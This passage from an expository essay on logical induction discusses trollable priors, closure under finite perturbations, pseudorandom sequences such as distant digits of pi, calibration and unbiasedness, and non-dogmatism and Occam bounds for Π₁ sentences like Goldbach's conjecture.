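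The reply works better for independent sentences, which can never be proved or refuted, so the reasoner is left with the limiting belief. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem, a troll can't affect that limit. But the limit depends on the weights. In the five-sentence example, P(A) ends at 1/2 after "A implies B" and B, because A and "not A" have the same weight. If A had a weight of 0.3 and "not A" a weight of 0.1, the same theorems would leave P(A) at 3/4. Swapping those two weights would leave it at 1/4. Reasoners with different weights could agree about every theorem and still disagree about A forever. Since the theorems leave A open, they can't show which reasoner is closer to the truth.

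Giving every sentence the same weight as its negation, as Appel does, removes the most obvious source of bias but not all of it. In the original five-sentence example, A and "not A" had equal weights, and P(A) still started at 53/120 because of the implication.

The fixed weights also give the reasoner a false model of where theorems come from. The reasoner is certain that either S or "not S" will eventually be announced, but if S is independent and the announcements are theorems, neither ever will be. With weights of 0.01 each, the reasoner's prior chance of seeing 500 announcements that leave S open and include neither S nor "not S" is less than 1 in 20,000. A statistician who saw something so improbable would probably question the model. Eisenstat's reasoner still gives S at least a 1% chance of being the next announcement, and this unfounded expectation is what keeps a troll from pushing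 P(S) below 1%.

The reasoner makes the same mistake about a troll. After the troll has announced a thousand implications selected to count against S, the reasoner still expects the next announcement to be an ordinary random draw. This limits the damage the troll can do, but it also means the reasoner never recognises that the troll is selecting what to announce.

The prior also learns little from patterns. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski calls it "dumb" because it can't infer hidden rules from the data. It assumes that if a general law holds, the law itself will eventually be announced. In the simplified calculation above, suppose S is a general law and each t is one of its instances. When the reasoner learns that S implies these instances, P(S) falls to 0.1, and as they are confirmed it rises back to 0.5. Confirming a million more would not raise P(S) further,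 although most mathematicians would by then be more confident in the law.

Appel tried to make the prior learn such patterns. In this version, the reasoner keeps a collection of small programs that each accept or reject lists of sentences within a time limit. It discards any program that rejects the theorems seen so far and lets the rest influence what the imagined announcer says next. Programs that describe a real regularity should remain and gain influence as the reasoner discards others. However, a program may at some point reject both S and "not S", so the reasoner expects even a reliable rule to stop applying eventually.

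A more basic problem comes from the property that makes the prior computable. The reasoner has to be nearly certain that S or "not S" will appear within a known number of draws. It therefore can't learn that neither will appear for an astronomically long time, even when S is independent and that prediction is correct. Demski asked in 2020 whether every untrollable prior must have this limitation. His argument about the listener that trusts its speaker suggests that the problem is fundamental. But he noted that the argument doesn't address trolling directly, so it doesn't rule out a computable prior that learns general rules and still resists a troll.

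## One sentence on one day: Goldbach's conjecture in a logical inductor

Eisenstat's prior keeps the probability of an undecided sentence within fixed bounds, but the logical induction criterion guarantees no such bounds on a single day. Suppose a logical inductor assigns Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.98 on day 23. Two others, working from the same theorems in the same order, could assign it 0.02 and 0 that day and still meet the criterion.

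### Changing the prices on day 23

If two computable sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem closure under finite perturbations. Someone could therefore take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to 0, including the price of "1+1=2", and still have a logical inductor.

This works because the criterion allows any finite loss. Each trader orders a finite number of shares on day 23, so its gain from that day is finite even when the shares are free.

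Traders can also look back at old prices, so a proof has to rule out a trader that profits later by reacting to the altered prices of day 23. If such a trader exploited the altered sequence, a copycat could exploit the original one. The copycat would store the altered prices for day 23 in its program, place no orders that day, and on every other day place the orders the exploiter would have placed. This is simplest when only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any day, as in the paper's own algorithm, because the copied prices then fit in a finite table. The two traders' net worths would differ only by the result of the exploiter's order on day 23, so if one had limited losses and unlimited gains, the other would too. But no trader can exploit the original sequence, so no trader can exploit the altered one.

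The argument covers any finite number of days, so a logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for its first trillion days. They can't be nonsense on infinitely many days that are easy to predict. If every price fell to 0 on days 23, 230, 2,300 and so on, a trader could buy a share of "1+1=2" on each of those days and gain a dollar every time, without limit. The price of Goldbach's conjecture also couldn't stay at 0 from day 23 onwards unless PA refutes the conjecture. Otherwise, a trader could collect a free share every day, and its net worth would grow by $1 a day in the open worlds where the conjecture is true.

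So for any fraction between 0 and 1, some logical inductor gives Goldbach's conjecture exactly that price on day 23. Someone who knew only that a logical inductor had priced the conjecture at 98 cents that day would have learned nothing about the conjecture. The 2018 objection is correct on this point, and it applies more strongly here than to Eisenstat's prior.

The paper's stronger theorems concern whole lists of sentences, so they do not help with a single sentence. One theorem is that if every sentence on an efficiently computable list is provable, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. For a list that repeats Goldbach's conjecture forever, this guarantees only that the price will eventually approach $1 if PA proves the conjecture.

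### Why the price cannot swing forever

The criterion does constrain the sequence of prices as a whole. If the price of Goldbach's conjecture swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader that bought low and sold high would exploit the market. But a trader's orders have to vary continuously with the prices, so it can't follow an abrupt rule like "buy below 40 cents".

A smoother version always holds between zero and one share. When the price is below 40 cents, it buys a fraction of what it needs to reach one full share, and that fraction rises steadily from zero at 40 cents to one at 39 cents. When the price is above 60 cents, it sells a fraction of what it holds, and that fraction rises steadily from zero at 60 cents to one at 61 cents. It buys only below 40 cents and sells only above 60 cents, so each full swing from below 39 cents to above 61 cents earns it at least 20 cents.

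This trader's strategy doesn't depend on whether the conjecture is true. At worst it ends up with one worthless share that it bought for less than 40 cents, so its net worth never falls below −$0.40 in any open world. The same strategy works with any other pair of prices, however close together, so the price must converge.

Choosing the theorems cleverly does not let a troll keep the price from settling. Suppose the troll is a program that reads each day's prices before it picks the next theorem. Its list of theorems is still computable, so it counts as a deductive process, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets the logical induction criterion for every deductive process. The price may still move a great deal before it settles.

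The criterion doesn't limit how many times a price can swing before it converges. If we overwrite a logical inductor's price for Goldbach's conjecture on the first two million days, with 10 cents on odd days and 90 cents on even days, and leave later prices unchanged, the result is still a logical inductor by the closure theorem. The trader above earns 80 cents on each of a million swings, or $800,000 in all. Someone watching the price could not tell from the criterion whether the swings were nearly over, and no program can work out in general how long convergence will take.

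### Conditioning on a prior that keeps changing

The trolling theorem is about reasoners that start with one computable prior and condition it on one theorem after another. A logical inductor does not have to set its prices that way. The paper's algorithm computes new prices every day from the theorems listed so far, the past prices and the orders of a growing number of traders.

When the troll announces "x implies t", a Bayesian that doubts t has to lower its probability for x. For a logical inductor, the announcement rules out the worlds where x is true and t is false, so the price of x should not stay above the price of t. The market can satisfy this by raising the price of t. If a successful trader already buys a family of theorems that includes t, the price of x may hardly move.

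Conditioning can still produce a logical inductor. In 2016 Garrabrant described a variant called a universal inductor. Each day it has a full probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, in which each digit can represent whether one basic sentence is true. It receives no theorems. To reason about PA, a user conditions the distribution for day n on the theorems listed by that day. The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor for PA if the list is efficiently computable.

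On any single day, this reasoner applies Bayes' rule to a computable prior, like the reasoner in the trolling theorem. It avoids endless trolling because it revises that prior every day. If the user kept the distribution from day 23 and went on conditioning it on new theorems, a troll could again drive the belief in an undecided conjecture up and down as often as it liked, as long as that distribution gave some probability to everything that Boolean algebra allows.

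The daily distributions approach a limit that resists trolls even without further revision. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit prices of a logical inductor give a positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. If PA does not refute Goldbach's conjecture, this includes the theory made up of PA and the conjecture. Call the conjecture G and suppose the limit gives that combination a probability of 0.001. Then for any set of theorems of PA,

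P(G given the theorems) = P(G and the theorems) / P(the theorems) ≥ 0.001,

because the top of the fraction is at least 0.001 and the bottom is at most 1. No selection of theorems can push the belief any lower. This is the first of Demski's three ways out, a prior that no program can compute. A universal inductor approaches such a prior by computable steps, but its distribution on day 23 may be nothing like the limit.

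### How the algorithm sets a price

Very many price sequences satisfy the criterion, and the paper's algorithm produces one of them. The algorithm gives Goldbach's conjecture a definite price on day 23, so that price might carry information that the criterion alone does not guarantee.

The algorithm starts with a list of all the efficient traders. The first trader joins on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on, so at most 23 of them can influence the prices on day 23. Many of these traders take large risks, so the algorithm runs separate copies of each one with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget in an open world.

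It then combines all these budgeted traders into one firm. Trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2^(k+b) in the firm's orders. The weights shrink so quickly that the firm would lose at most $2 even if every budgeted trader lost its whole budget.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth is. For a sentence priced between $0 and $1, the firm's buying and selling must nearly cancel out. The firm may still buy at $1 or sell at $0, because neither trade can make a profit. Suitable prices exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm uses only fractions, so its prices may be slightly off, and the firm can gain up to 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains total at most $1 over all days.

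A small example shows what kind of price comes out. Suppose only two traders deal in Goldbach's conjecture and neither is near the limit of its budgets. At a price of p, the first on the list orders 0.9 − p shares and the second orders 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. Each place further down the list halves a trader's weight, so the firm's order is zero when

2 × (0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 0,

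which gives a price of 70 cents. If the two traders had been listed the other way round, the price would have been 50 cents. Neither figure reflects any evidence about even numbers or primes.

In a real list, the first 23 traders would probably be very short programs, and perhaps none of them would trade on Goldbach's conjecture. On any day the algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above 0, so a sentence it has not yet reached is priced at 0 by default. One way of building a universal inductor instead gives 50% to each basic sentence it has not reached. Either price would mean only that no trader had reached the conjecture yet.

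The algorithm does add something that the criterion lacks, which is a limit on how much each trader can gain. The firm as a whole never gains more than $1, and the losses of its other members never come to more than $2. The weighted gain of any one member is therefore at most $3, so trader k with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose the buy-low, sell-high trader is fifth on the list. It never risks more than 40 cents, so a budget of $1 is enough, and its gains can't exceed 3 × 2⁶ = $192. It earns at least 20 cents on each full swing, so the price of Goldbach's conjecture can make at most 960 full swings after the trader joins, whichever theorems a troll selects. If the trader were fiftieth on the list, the limit would be about 34 quadrillion swings.

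### Whether the order of the theorems affects the limit

With Eisenstat's prior, the final beliefs don't depend on the order of the theorems, but the logical induction criterion allows final beliefs that do.

For example, adding an extra trader to the firm can make the price of an independent sentence φ converge to 30 cents. This trader has far more money than the others, and it buys φ below 30 cents and sells it above. A share bought at 20 cents gains 80 cents if φ is true and loses 20 cents if φ is false. Weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, these results average to a gain of 10 cents, and every trade it makes has a positive average in this sense. The trader could therefore lose a lot in the worlds where φ is false only if it gained a lot in the worlds where φ is true, and vice versa. Because the algorithm sets prices that limit the firm's gains, it also limits this trader's losses. If the price settled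 anywhere other than 30 cents, the trader would keep profiting forever, so the limit price must be 30 cents.

The same method works for any target strictly between $0 and $1. A procedure could therefore use a target of 30 cents if "1+1=2" comes first on the list of theorems and 70 cents if it doesn't. Two lists of the same theorems would then lead to different limits, and both sequences of prices would be logical inductors.

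Other designs make the order irrelevant. Consider a universal inductor that a user conditions each day on the theorems listed so far. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem, which they call affine coherence, that ties the price of the nth sentence on day n to its limit price. For an efficiently computable list of sentences whose limit prices themselves settle on some value, the daily prices must approach the same value. One can apply this to the conjunction of all theorems listed by day n, and again to that conjunction with φ added. It follows that the belief in φ approaches

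P_∞(φ and all of PA) / P_∞(all of PA).

This formula does not depend on the order of the theorems, so any two efficiently computable lists that cover all of PA lead to the same limit.

No published result appears to settle the question for the paper's own algorithm with a fixed list of traders. The order of the theorems determines which worlds have not been ruled out by a given day, and therefore how much each trader can still bet. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the order affects where a price ends up.

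### The complaint about asymptotic guarantees

The best-developed criticism of guarantees like these appears in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a LessWrong discussion of a blog post whose author gives his name as Rob. He accepts the theorems but thinks the definition of exploitation is too weak, because it depends only on whether a trader can make an infinite profit, regardless of how quickly the market corrects the mispricing that the trader was using.

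The problem grows when one wants many good properties at once. Each property may depend on a different trader, and only finitely many traders have joined by any given day, so there may never be a day when all the properties hold, even approximately. Rob compares this with two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method usually approaches the answer quickly. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order also gets arbitrarily close eventually, but nobody would want to use it.

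He also imagines changing the algorithm so that it stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, a number far too large to write out in digits. The algorithm would lose the paper's guarantee, but nobody alive would ever see it produce a different price. Conversely, the closure theorem implies that someone could ruin every price that anybody will ever see and the sequence would still meet the criterion. Whether a sequence meets the criterion therefore doesn't determine whether its prices are sensible within a human lifetime.

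One participant replied that long-run results are normal in theoretical computer science, and that this one should be read as proof that certain goals are achievable at all. Ordinary Bayesian inference has no deadline that holds in every case either, since nobody can tell apart two hypotheses that make the same predictions for a thousand years until those years have passed. Another participant thought a long-run result is encouraging when good short-run results usually come with it, but saw little reason to expect that here.

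A third participant, who uses logical induction in research, argued that a uniform deadline would be too much to ask. If nothing distinguishes the thousand possible values of three consecutive digits far out in π, each should cost about a tenth of a cent. A trader with the right value written into its program can then multiply its money by a thousand. Some trader has this kind of advantage on any day, however late, so large profits never become impossible. It would be more reasonable to limit each trader's total gain without saying when the gain occurs, much as learning theorists count a learner's mistakes. The algorithm already does this, and the limits would mean more if simpler traders started with more money. Rob agreed that a good ordering of the traders might produce something useful, but thought the usefulness would then come from the ordering, since the criterion doesn't depend on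 it.

Such a limit restricts the price of Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose the fifth trader on the list buys one share whenever the price is half a cent or less, with its orders tapering off just above that. As long as nobody has refuted the conjecture, each share adds at least 99.5 cents to the trader's net worth in the worlds where the conjecture is true. With a budget of $1, the trader can't gain more than $192, so after it joins, the price can be half a cent or less on at most 192 days. This resembles the lower bound in Eisenstat's prior, but it allows up to 192 exceptions, and day 23 could be one of them. The limit depends only on the trader's place in the list, so it would be the same for a false conjecture that nobody had yet refuted.

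## Decidable sentences that look random: distant digits of π

A logical inductor's price for one sentence on one day can be nonsense, but its prices can't keep repeating the same mistake along an endless list of similar sentences, because a trader could keep profiting from it. The usual example of such a list is a series of claims about distant digits of π.

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage observed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with probability theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that this difficulty is "entirely general", because it concerns logical consequence and not just π. Suppose the prize is $1 for naming the digit. A guess wins 10 cents on average, so computing the digit is worth at most 90 cents. To work this out before computing the digit, the bettor must give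 each possible value a probability of 10%, which a logical inductor can do but a coherent reasoner can't. A logical inductor's probabilities for such digits approach 10% if no efficient method can predict them.

### Digits too far out to compute

Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentences "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height. For n = 1, 2 and 3, Ack(n,n) is 3, 7 and 61. Counting from the decimal point, those digits of π are 1, 6 and 5, so the first three sentences are false. The fourth position is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3, which is much too far out for any computer to calculate the digit there.

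Each sentence on the list is still easy to write down because it gives the digit's position with a short formula, so the list is efficiently computable. Each sentence is also decidable, since a long enough calculation would produce the digit.

No known theorem about π implies that a tenth of these digits are 7s. As Yuan points out, nobody has proved that π is normal in base 10, which would mean that every digit and every string of digits turns up as often as in a random sequence. Even a proof of normality wouldn't be enough, because the Ackermann positions are so sparse that every one of them could hold a 7 without changing the overall frequencies. The 10% therefore rests on an assumption that these particular digits behave as if random.

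### What it means to look random

The digits of π are fixed, so they can look random only to a reasoner with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise using methods of selecting sentences from a list. On day n, a method gives the nth sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, where 1 selects the sentence and 0 leaves it out. Fractional weights let the selection vary continuously with the market's prices. The weights must add up to infinity, so that the method never stops selecting.

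The method must also run in polynomial time, but it can use all the market's prices up to that day. One method might select every second sentence, and another might select sentences priced above 50 cents.

Let tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. A list of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a particular logical inductor, if for every such method

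(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

A list of sentences is pseudorandom if every efficient way of selecting sentences from it gives the same long-run rate of truth. A list decided by independent tosses of a biased coin would have this property with probability 1. The Ackermann list is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if no efficient method can select positions where the long-run rate of 7s is higher or lower than 10%.

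Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficiently computable list of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

To see why, suppose the price of the nth Ackermann sentence kept dropping below 7 cents. A trader could buy whenever the price was below 8 cents, tapering its orders so that they varied continuously. The amounts it bought would be weights chosen by an efficient method, so by pseudorandomness, 10% of its shares would pay $1 in the long run. The trader would pay at most 8 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average.

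But the payouts may come very late. Until the deductive process settles a sentence, some open world may make it false, so a trader that bought every day could face growing losses in those worlds. The trader in the proof avoids this by never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled sentences. Each day it spends a limited time checking whether earlier sentences have settled, and it buys more only when they have. Since every sentence on the list settles eventually, the trader's profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price can't keep dropping below 7 cents. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price from staying too high.

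This trader would be extremely slow with the Ackermann digits. If it bought a full share of the fourth sentence, it would have to wait for digit Ack(4,4) before buying anything else. Within a human lifetime, direct calculation would settle only the first three sentences, all of them false. If a real logical inductor priced the fourth at 10 cents, that price would probably come from a trader that had made money on ordinary digits of π and applied the same rule to the Ackermann digits. The criterion does not determine how soon such a trader would have enough influence to set that price.

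### What the 10% conveys

Since all the sentences end up with nearly the same price, the 10 cents conveys the rate of truth in the list but not which sentences are true. If a tenth of them are true and the shared price is q, the average squared error is

0.09 + (q − 0.1)².

The first part comes from not knowing which sentences are true, and no choice of q can reduce it. The second part is the added error from getting the rate wrong, which raises the total from 0.09 at 10 cents to 0.25 at 50 cents.

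A price of 0 would give an average squared error of 0.10, barely worse than the 0.09 for the correct price of 0.10. But a trader could then get shares for free and gain a dollar on about one in ten of them, so the logical induction criterion rules out staying at 0.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) develops a logic that can formalise the principle of indifference, the idea that sentences about which we are equally ignorant should have equal probabilities. For a digit with ten possible values, this principle also gives each value a probability of 10%, without any experience of other digits.

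A logical inductor has to learn how often each outcome occurs, which matters when the outcomes are not equally common. About 30% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1. Suppose the same is true of 3^Ack(n,n), and that no efficient method can predict the first digit. A logical inductor's prices for "the first digit is a 1" would then approach 30 cents. Someone who treated the nine possible first digits as equally likely would assign a probability of 11%, and would lose an average of 19 cents on each share they sold at 11 cents.

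The rate can also change along the list. Yuan's example is that a very large number N, before anyone tests it for divisors, has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 near 10¹⁰⁰ and 1 in 2,300 near 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A more general version of the theorem covers rates like this, provided that an efficient method can calculate the rate and none can improve on it. A computer can quickly find out whether a number of either size is prime, so a probability based only on size would soon be out of date.

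In a comment on Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, described how prices improve when better information exists. Suppose two lists contain sentences that are hard to decide, but the nth sentence on one list usually has the same truth value as the nth sentence on the other. The prices of the paired sentences will approach each other, except where a difference between them predicts the truth even more accurately. The price for the Ackermann digits therefore stays at 10% if no efficient method can find a useful connection of this kind.

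### Calibration and bias

Many lists are not pseudorandom, and a logical inductor's prices on them may vary widely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker result, called recurring unbiasedness, for any efficiently computable list of decidable sentences. For every efficient method of selecting sentences, consider the average difference between price and truth:

[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

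As n grows, this average keeps coming back arbitrarily close to 0. If it settles on any value, that value is 0.

Calibration is a special case. Suppose a method selects infinitely many sentences, all of which the inductor gives a probability between 79% and 81%. If the share of these sentences that are true converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

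Calibration on its own is easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner has given 80% to a hundred sentences and only 60 of them are true. If it also gives 80% to a hundred sentences it has already proved, then 160 out of 200 are true and it is perfectly calibrated at 80%, even though the new probabilities are too low. Unbiasedness prevents this from continuing forever, because an efficient method could select the sentences with known proofs and reveal that their probabilities are 20 percentage points too low.

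This also limits what a troll can do. A logical inductor could be as wrong about a hundred digits of π as the trolled Bayesian reasoner was, but it couldn't stay that wrong forever along an efficiently computable list of decidable claims. If the true claims were always priced low and the false ones high, a trader could buy every claim priced below 50 cents and make an unlimited profit without knowing anything about π. The 2018 objection therefore fails for the list as a whole, although it still applies to each individual claim.

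If prices along the whole list approach 10 cents, unbiasedness also implies that no efficient method can select a group of sentences whose rate of truth settles on anything other than 10%. In such a group, the average difference between price and truth would settle on something other than 0, which unbiasedness rules out.

### Correct prices that look badly calibrated

If the fraction of true sentences in a list never converges, even a reasoner that assigns the right probabilities can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a list called "clusters", which has blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in the kth block are all true if digit Ack(k,k) of π is even and all false if it is odd.

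Someone who can't predict these digits should give every sentence far down the list a probability of 50%. The share of true sentences, however, swings widely:

| Block | Number of sentences | Truth value | Share of all sentences so far that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | False | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | True | 91% |
| 3 | 100 | False | 9% |
| 4 | 1,000 | Unknown | 91% if true, 1% if false |

Each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier blocks together, so the latest block dominates the average. If a reasoner gave every sentence a probability of 50%, its probabilities would seem much too low after the second block and much too high after the third. They would look well calibrated only briefly, as the share of true sentences passed through 50%. Recurring unbiasedness allows this because it only requires the average difference to keep returning to 0.

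A trader can't easily profit from the swings. Selling every sentence in the fourth block at 50 cents would gain $500 if they are false and lose $500 if they are true. In the fifth block, the gain or loss would be $5,000. To keep its possible losses within a fixed limit, a trader has to bet less on each sentence as the blocks get longer, so it ends up with something like one even-odds bet per block.

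Garrabrant and colleagues point out that people usually want the probability of a sentence on its own, which limits the value of judging the reasoner by its conditional probabilities instead. Given the truth of the first sentence in a block, the rest should have probabilities near 0 or 1. But calculating the 112th sentence's own probability from conditional probabilities could mean combining figures for 2¹¹¹ possible patterns of truth among the first 111, and small errors in so many figures would make the answer useless.

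*Logical Induction* instead considers only patient methods of selection, which put a limited total weight on the days between n and some much later day f(n). A patient method can't put heavy weight on a whole block before its digit is known. If, for every patient method, half of the selected sentences are true in the long run, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents. So on this list, a logical inductor approaches the right price while its calibration record still looks terrible.

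The guarantee is stronger when feedback is prompt. If a method selects sentences far enough apart that a program can work out whether each one is true before the next comes up, the average difference between probability and truth value converges to 0, instead of only returning there from time to time. On the clusters list, such a method might pick one sentence, wait for its digit to be computed, and pick the next from a much later block.

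The proof uses a trader that always bets a fixed fraction of its wealth and sells its shares once the answer is available. Suppose the selected sentences cost 50 cents each but 60% of them are true. A trader that starts with $1 and spends 5% of its wealth on each one gains 5% when the sentence is true and loses 5% when it is false. After a thousand sentences, 600 of them true, it has more than $6,000. Because it never bets everything it has, it can't lose more than its original dollar.

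### From a family to a single sentence

People usually want to know about one sentence, not a list. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the claim that a certain program outputs 17 on input 32, and suggest comparing it with several lists of sentences, including "the program outputs 17 on input n", "the program outputs n on input 32" and "the program's output on input n is greater than n".

The second list contains at most one true sentence, so its prices must approach 0. If the prices on the third list approach 97 cents, those on the first can't stay above 3 cents, because an output of 17 isn't greater than an input of 17 or more. As n grows, the prices have to satisfy every such relationship between sentences that an efficient method can write down.

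None of this determines the price of the sentence for input 32. That sentence appears on the first list only once, on day 32, and the theorem would still hold if its price that day were 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues say only that the price will "hopefully" become reasonable before the reasoner has the resources to run the program.

It is also unclear which list should count for a single sentence. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Consider the claim that 2^(2^33) + 1, a number with about 2.6 billion digits, is prime. It could belong to several families:

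| Family | Rate of primes |
|---|---|
| All numbers of about that size | About 1 in 6 billion |
| Numbers of that size with no factor below 34 billion | About 1 in 140 million |
| The 33 smaller numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 | 5 in 33, or about 15% |

The number belongs in the second family because any prime factor of it must be one more than a multiple of 2³⁵, about 34 billion. The first five Fermat numbers, which have the form 2^(2^n) + 1, are prime, and the next 28 are composite. Someone who noticed this pattern might ignore the 15% and expect all later ones to be composite. Yuan mentions probabilistic arguments by Boklan and Conway that support this conjecture.

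For long lists of sentences, a logical inductor doesn't have to choose a single family. If an efficient method can select numbers without small factors, and these are prime more often than the rest, the inductor has to give higher prices to the sentences saying they are prime. The same applies to any other group an efficient method can recognise. Two pseudorandom lists with different rates of true sentences can't share an infinite group of sentences in the same order if an efficient method can pick out that group in both, because the group would need to have both rates at once.

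But two lists with different rates can share one sentence, or a million, and the theorems don't determine which rate should apply to those sentences. If all later Fermat numbers are composite, the prices of the sentences saying they are prime must approach 0, but the price for n = 33 on day 33 could still be 15 cents.

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, raised a related concern in a comment on Yuan's post. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a user can't direct their algorithm to work on a chosen sentence. Corfield took this as a sign that logical induction would do little to explain what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture.

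He described someone who is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that when the height is 0, the formula correctly gives the area of a flat ring. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would pass this test, the person should now be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, sure of it. This is a clear case of evidence about a single mathematical claim, but someone has to estimate the 10%. A natural way is to use experience of how often wrong formulas pass such tests, which again raises the question of which formulas to compare.

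Benson-Tilsen argued that logical inductors can benefit from this kind of judgement too. If mathematicians repeatedly make accurate guesses using a procedure that an efficient program could imitate, some trader uses that procedure, and the prices must eventually become at least as accurate. Mike Shulman, another participant, doubted that many real mathematical analogies can be expressed as two efficiently computable lists of sentences that match one for one.

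The choice of family could matter in practice. *Math for AI safety* suggests that an AI agent could use a logical inductor's prices when it has not yet proved whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate. The agent might compare the program with others of the same length or with others that share some of its code, and the two groups might cooperate at very different rates. Over an endless, efficiently computable series of such programs, the inductor's prices would have to become unbiased on both groups. But the agent might meet this program only once, and the theorems would allow any price for it on that day.

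## Sentences one counterexample would refute: Goldbach's conjecture and the consistency of arithmetic

A logical inductor can give a single sentence almost any probability on a single day, but the limit of its probabilities over time is more constrained. Within one large class, called Π₁ sentences, a true sentence never has the same limit as a false one. A Π₁ sentence claims that every natural number passes some mechanical check, meaning a calculation that always finishes with a pass or a fail.

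Goldbach's conjecture belongs to this class. A program can check any even number above 2 by trying every pair of primes below it and looking for a pair that adds up to it. For example, 100 passes because it is 3 + 97. "Program M never stops" also belongs, because one can check for each n whether M is still running after n steps. "PA is consistent" belongs too, because a program can decode n as a text and check whether that text is a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. If it is, n is a counterexample.

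If a sentence of this kind is false, some number fails the check, and the calculation for that number gives a refutation in PA. If the sentence is true, PA may have no proof of it, since checking the cases one by one never ends. Gödel showed in 1931 that PA, if consistent, cannot prove "PA is consistent". PA cannot refute that sentence either, because the sentence is true and we assume PA proves nothing false.

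Every sentence in this class that is independent of PA is true. For example, showing that PA can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture would show that the conjecture is true, because if it were false, PA could refute it by checking a counterexample.

### A trader that buys each time the price halves

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit price of a sentence is above 0 unless the theory refutes it, and below 1 unless the theory proves it. They call this property non-dogmatism. Their proof sketch uses a trader with $1 to spend on a sentence φ. It buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. (As before, a full proof has to taper these orders.)

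| Price has fallen below | Shares held | Most the trader can have paid | Least net worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 25 cents | 2 | $0.75 | +$1.25 |
| 12.5 cents | 3 | $0.875 | +$2.125 |
| 0.1 cents | 10 | just under $1 | about +$9 |

The trader can never lose more than its dollar. If PA doesn't refute φ, then on every day φ is true in some open world, where each share is worth $1. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would buy more and more shares, and its net worth in those worlds would grow without limit. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price can't converge to 0. The same strategy applied to "not φ" keeps the price of an unprovable sentence from converging to 1.

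If φ is independent, the trader never realizes its gain, because none of these shares ever pays out. The argument also applies to false sentences that PA cannot refute, such as "PA is inconsistent", so their limit prices are above 0 too.

### How small the guaranteed price is

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a bound on how close to 0 or 1 the limit price can be. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. For each logical inductor there is a constant C above zero such that, for every sentence φ that the theory does not refute,

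P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

If the theory does not prove φ, the limit price of φ is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)), where C is a positive constant and κ(φ) is the length of the shortest description of φ. This is called an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple hypotheses, because it is further below 1 for sentences with shorter descriptions.

The proof uses a separate trader for each whole number k. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of each sentence φ, but only while the price is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ. These amounts add up to at most $1 over all sentences because no program the universal computer accepts is the beginning of another. If the limit price of some unrefuted sentence were less than half of trader k's buying price, the trader would eventually hold k + 1 shares of it. In an open world where the sentence is true, the trader would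 have gained at least k dollars.

Suppose that no constant C worked. Then every trader k would find such a sentence. A single trader could copy trader 2 at half scale, trader 8 at a quarter, trader 24 at an eighth, and so on. Its total risk would be at most $1. The copies would gain at least $1, $2, $3 and so on in suitable worlds, so the combined trader's possible gains would have no limit. Since no trader can exploit a logical inductor, some constant must work. (No program can compute κ exactly, but a trader can use estimates that improve as it runs more short programs for longer.)

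The guaranteed price is tiny. If C were 1, a 300-bit description, about as long as 37 characters of ordinary text, would guarantee a price of only 2^(−300), or about 5 × 10^(−91). The theorem doesn't give a value for C, which differs from one inductor to another. Its bounds hold only in the limit, whereas Eisenstat's prior has similar bounds that hold every day.

The bounds don't favour true sentences either. "PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent" have descriptions of nearly the same length, so they have nearly the same guaranteed minimum probability.

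### What the limit price reveals

For sentences claiming that every number passes a check, non-dogmatism leaves three possibilities:

| The sentence is | What PA does | Limit price |
|---|---|---|
| False | Refutes it | 0 |
| True and provable | Proves it | 1 |
| True but unprovable | Neither | Strictly between 0 and 1 |

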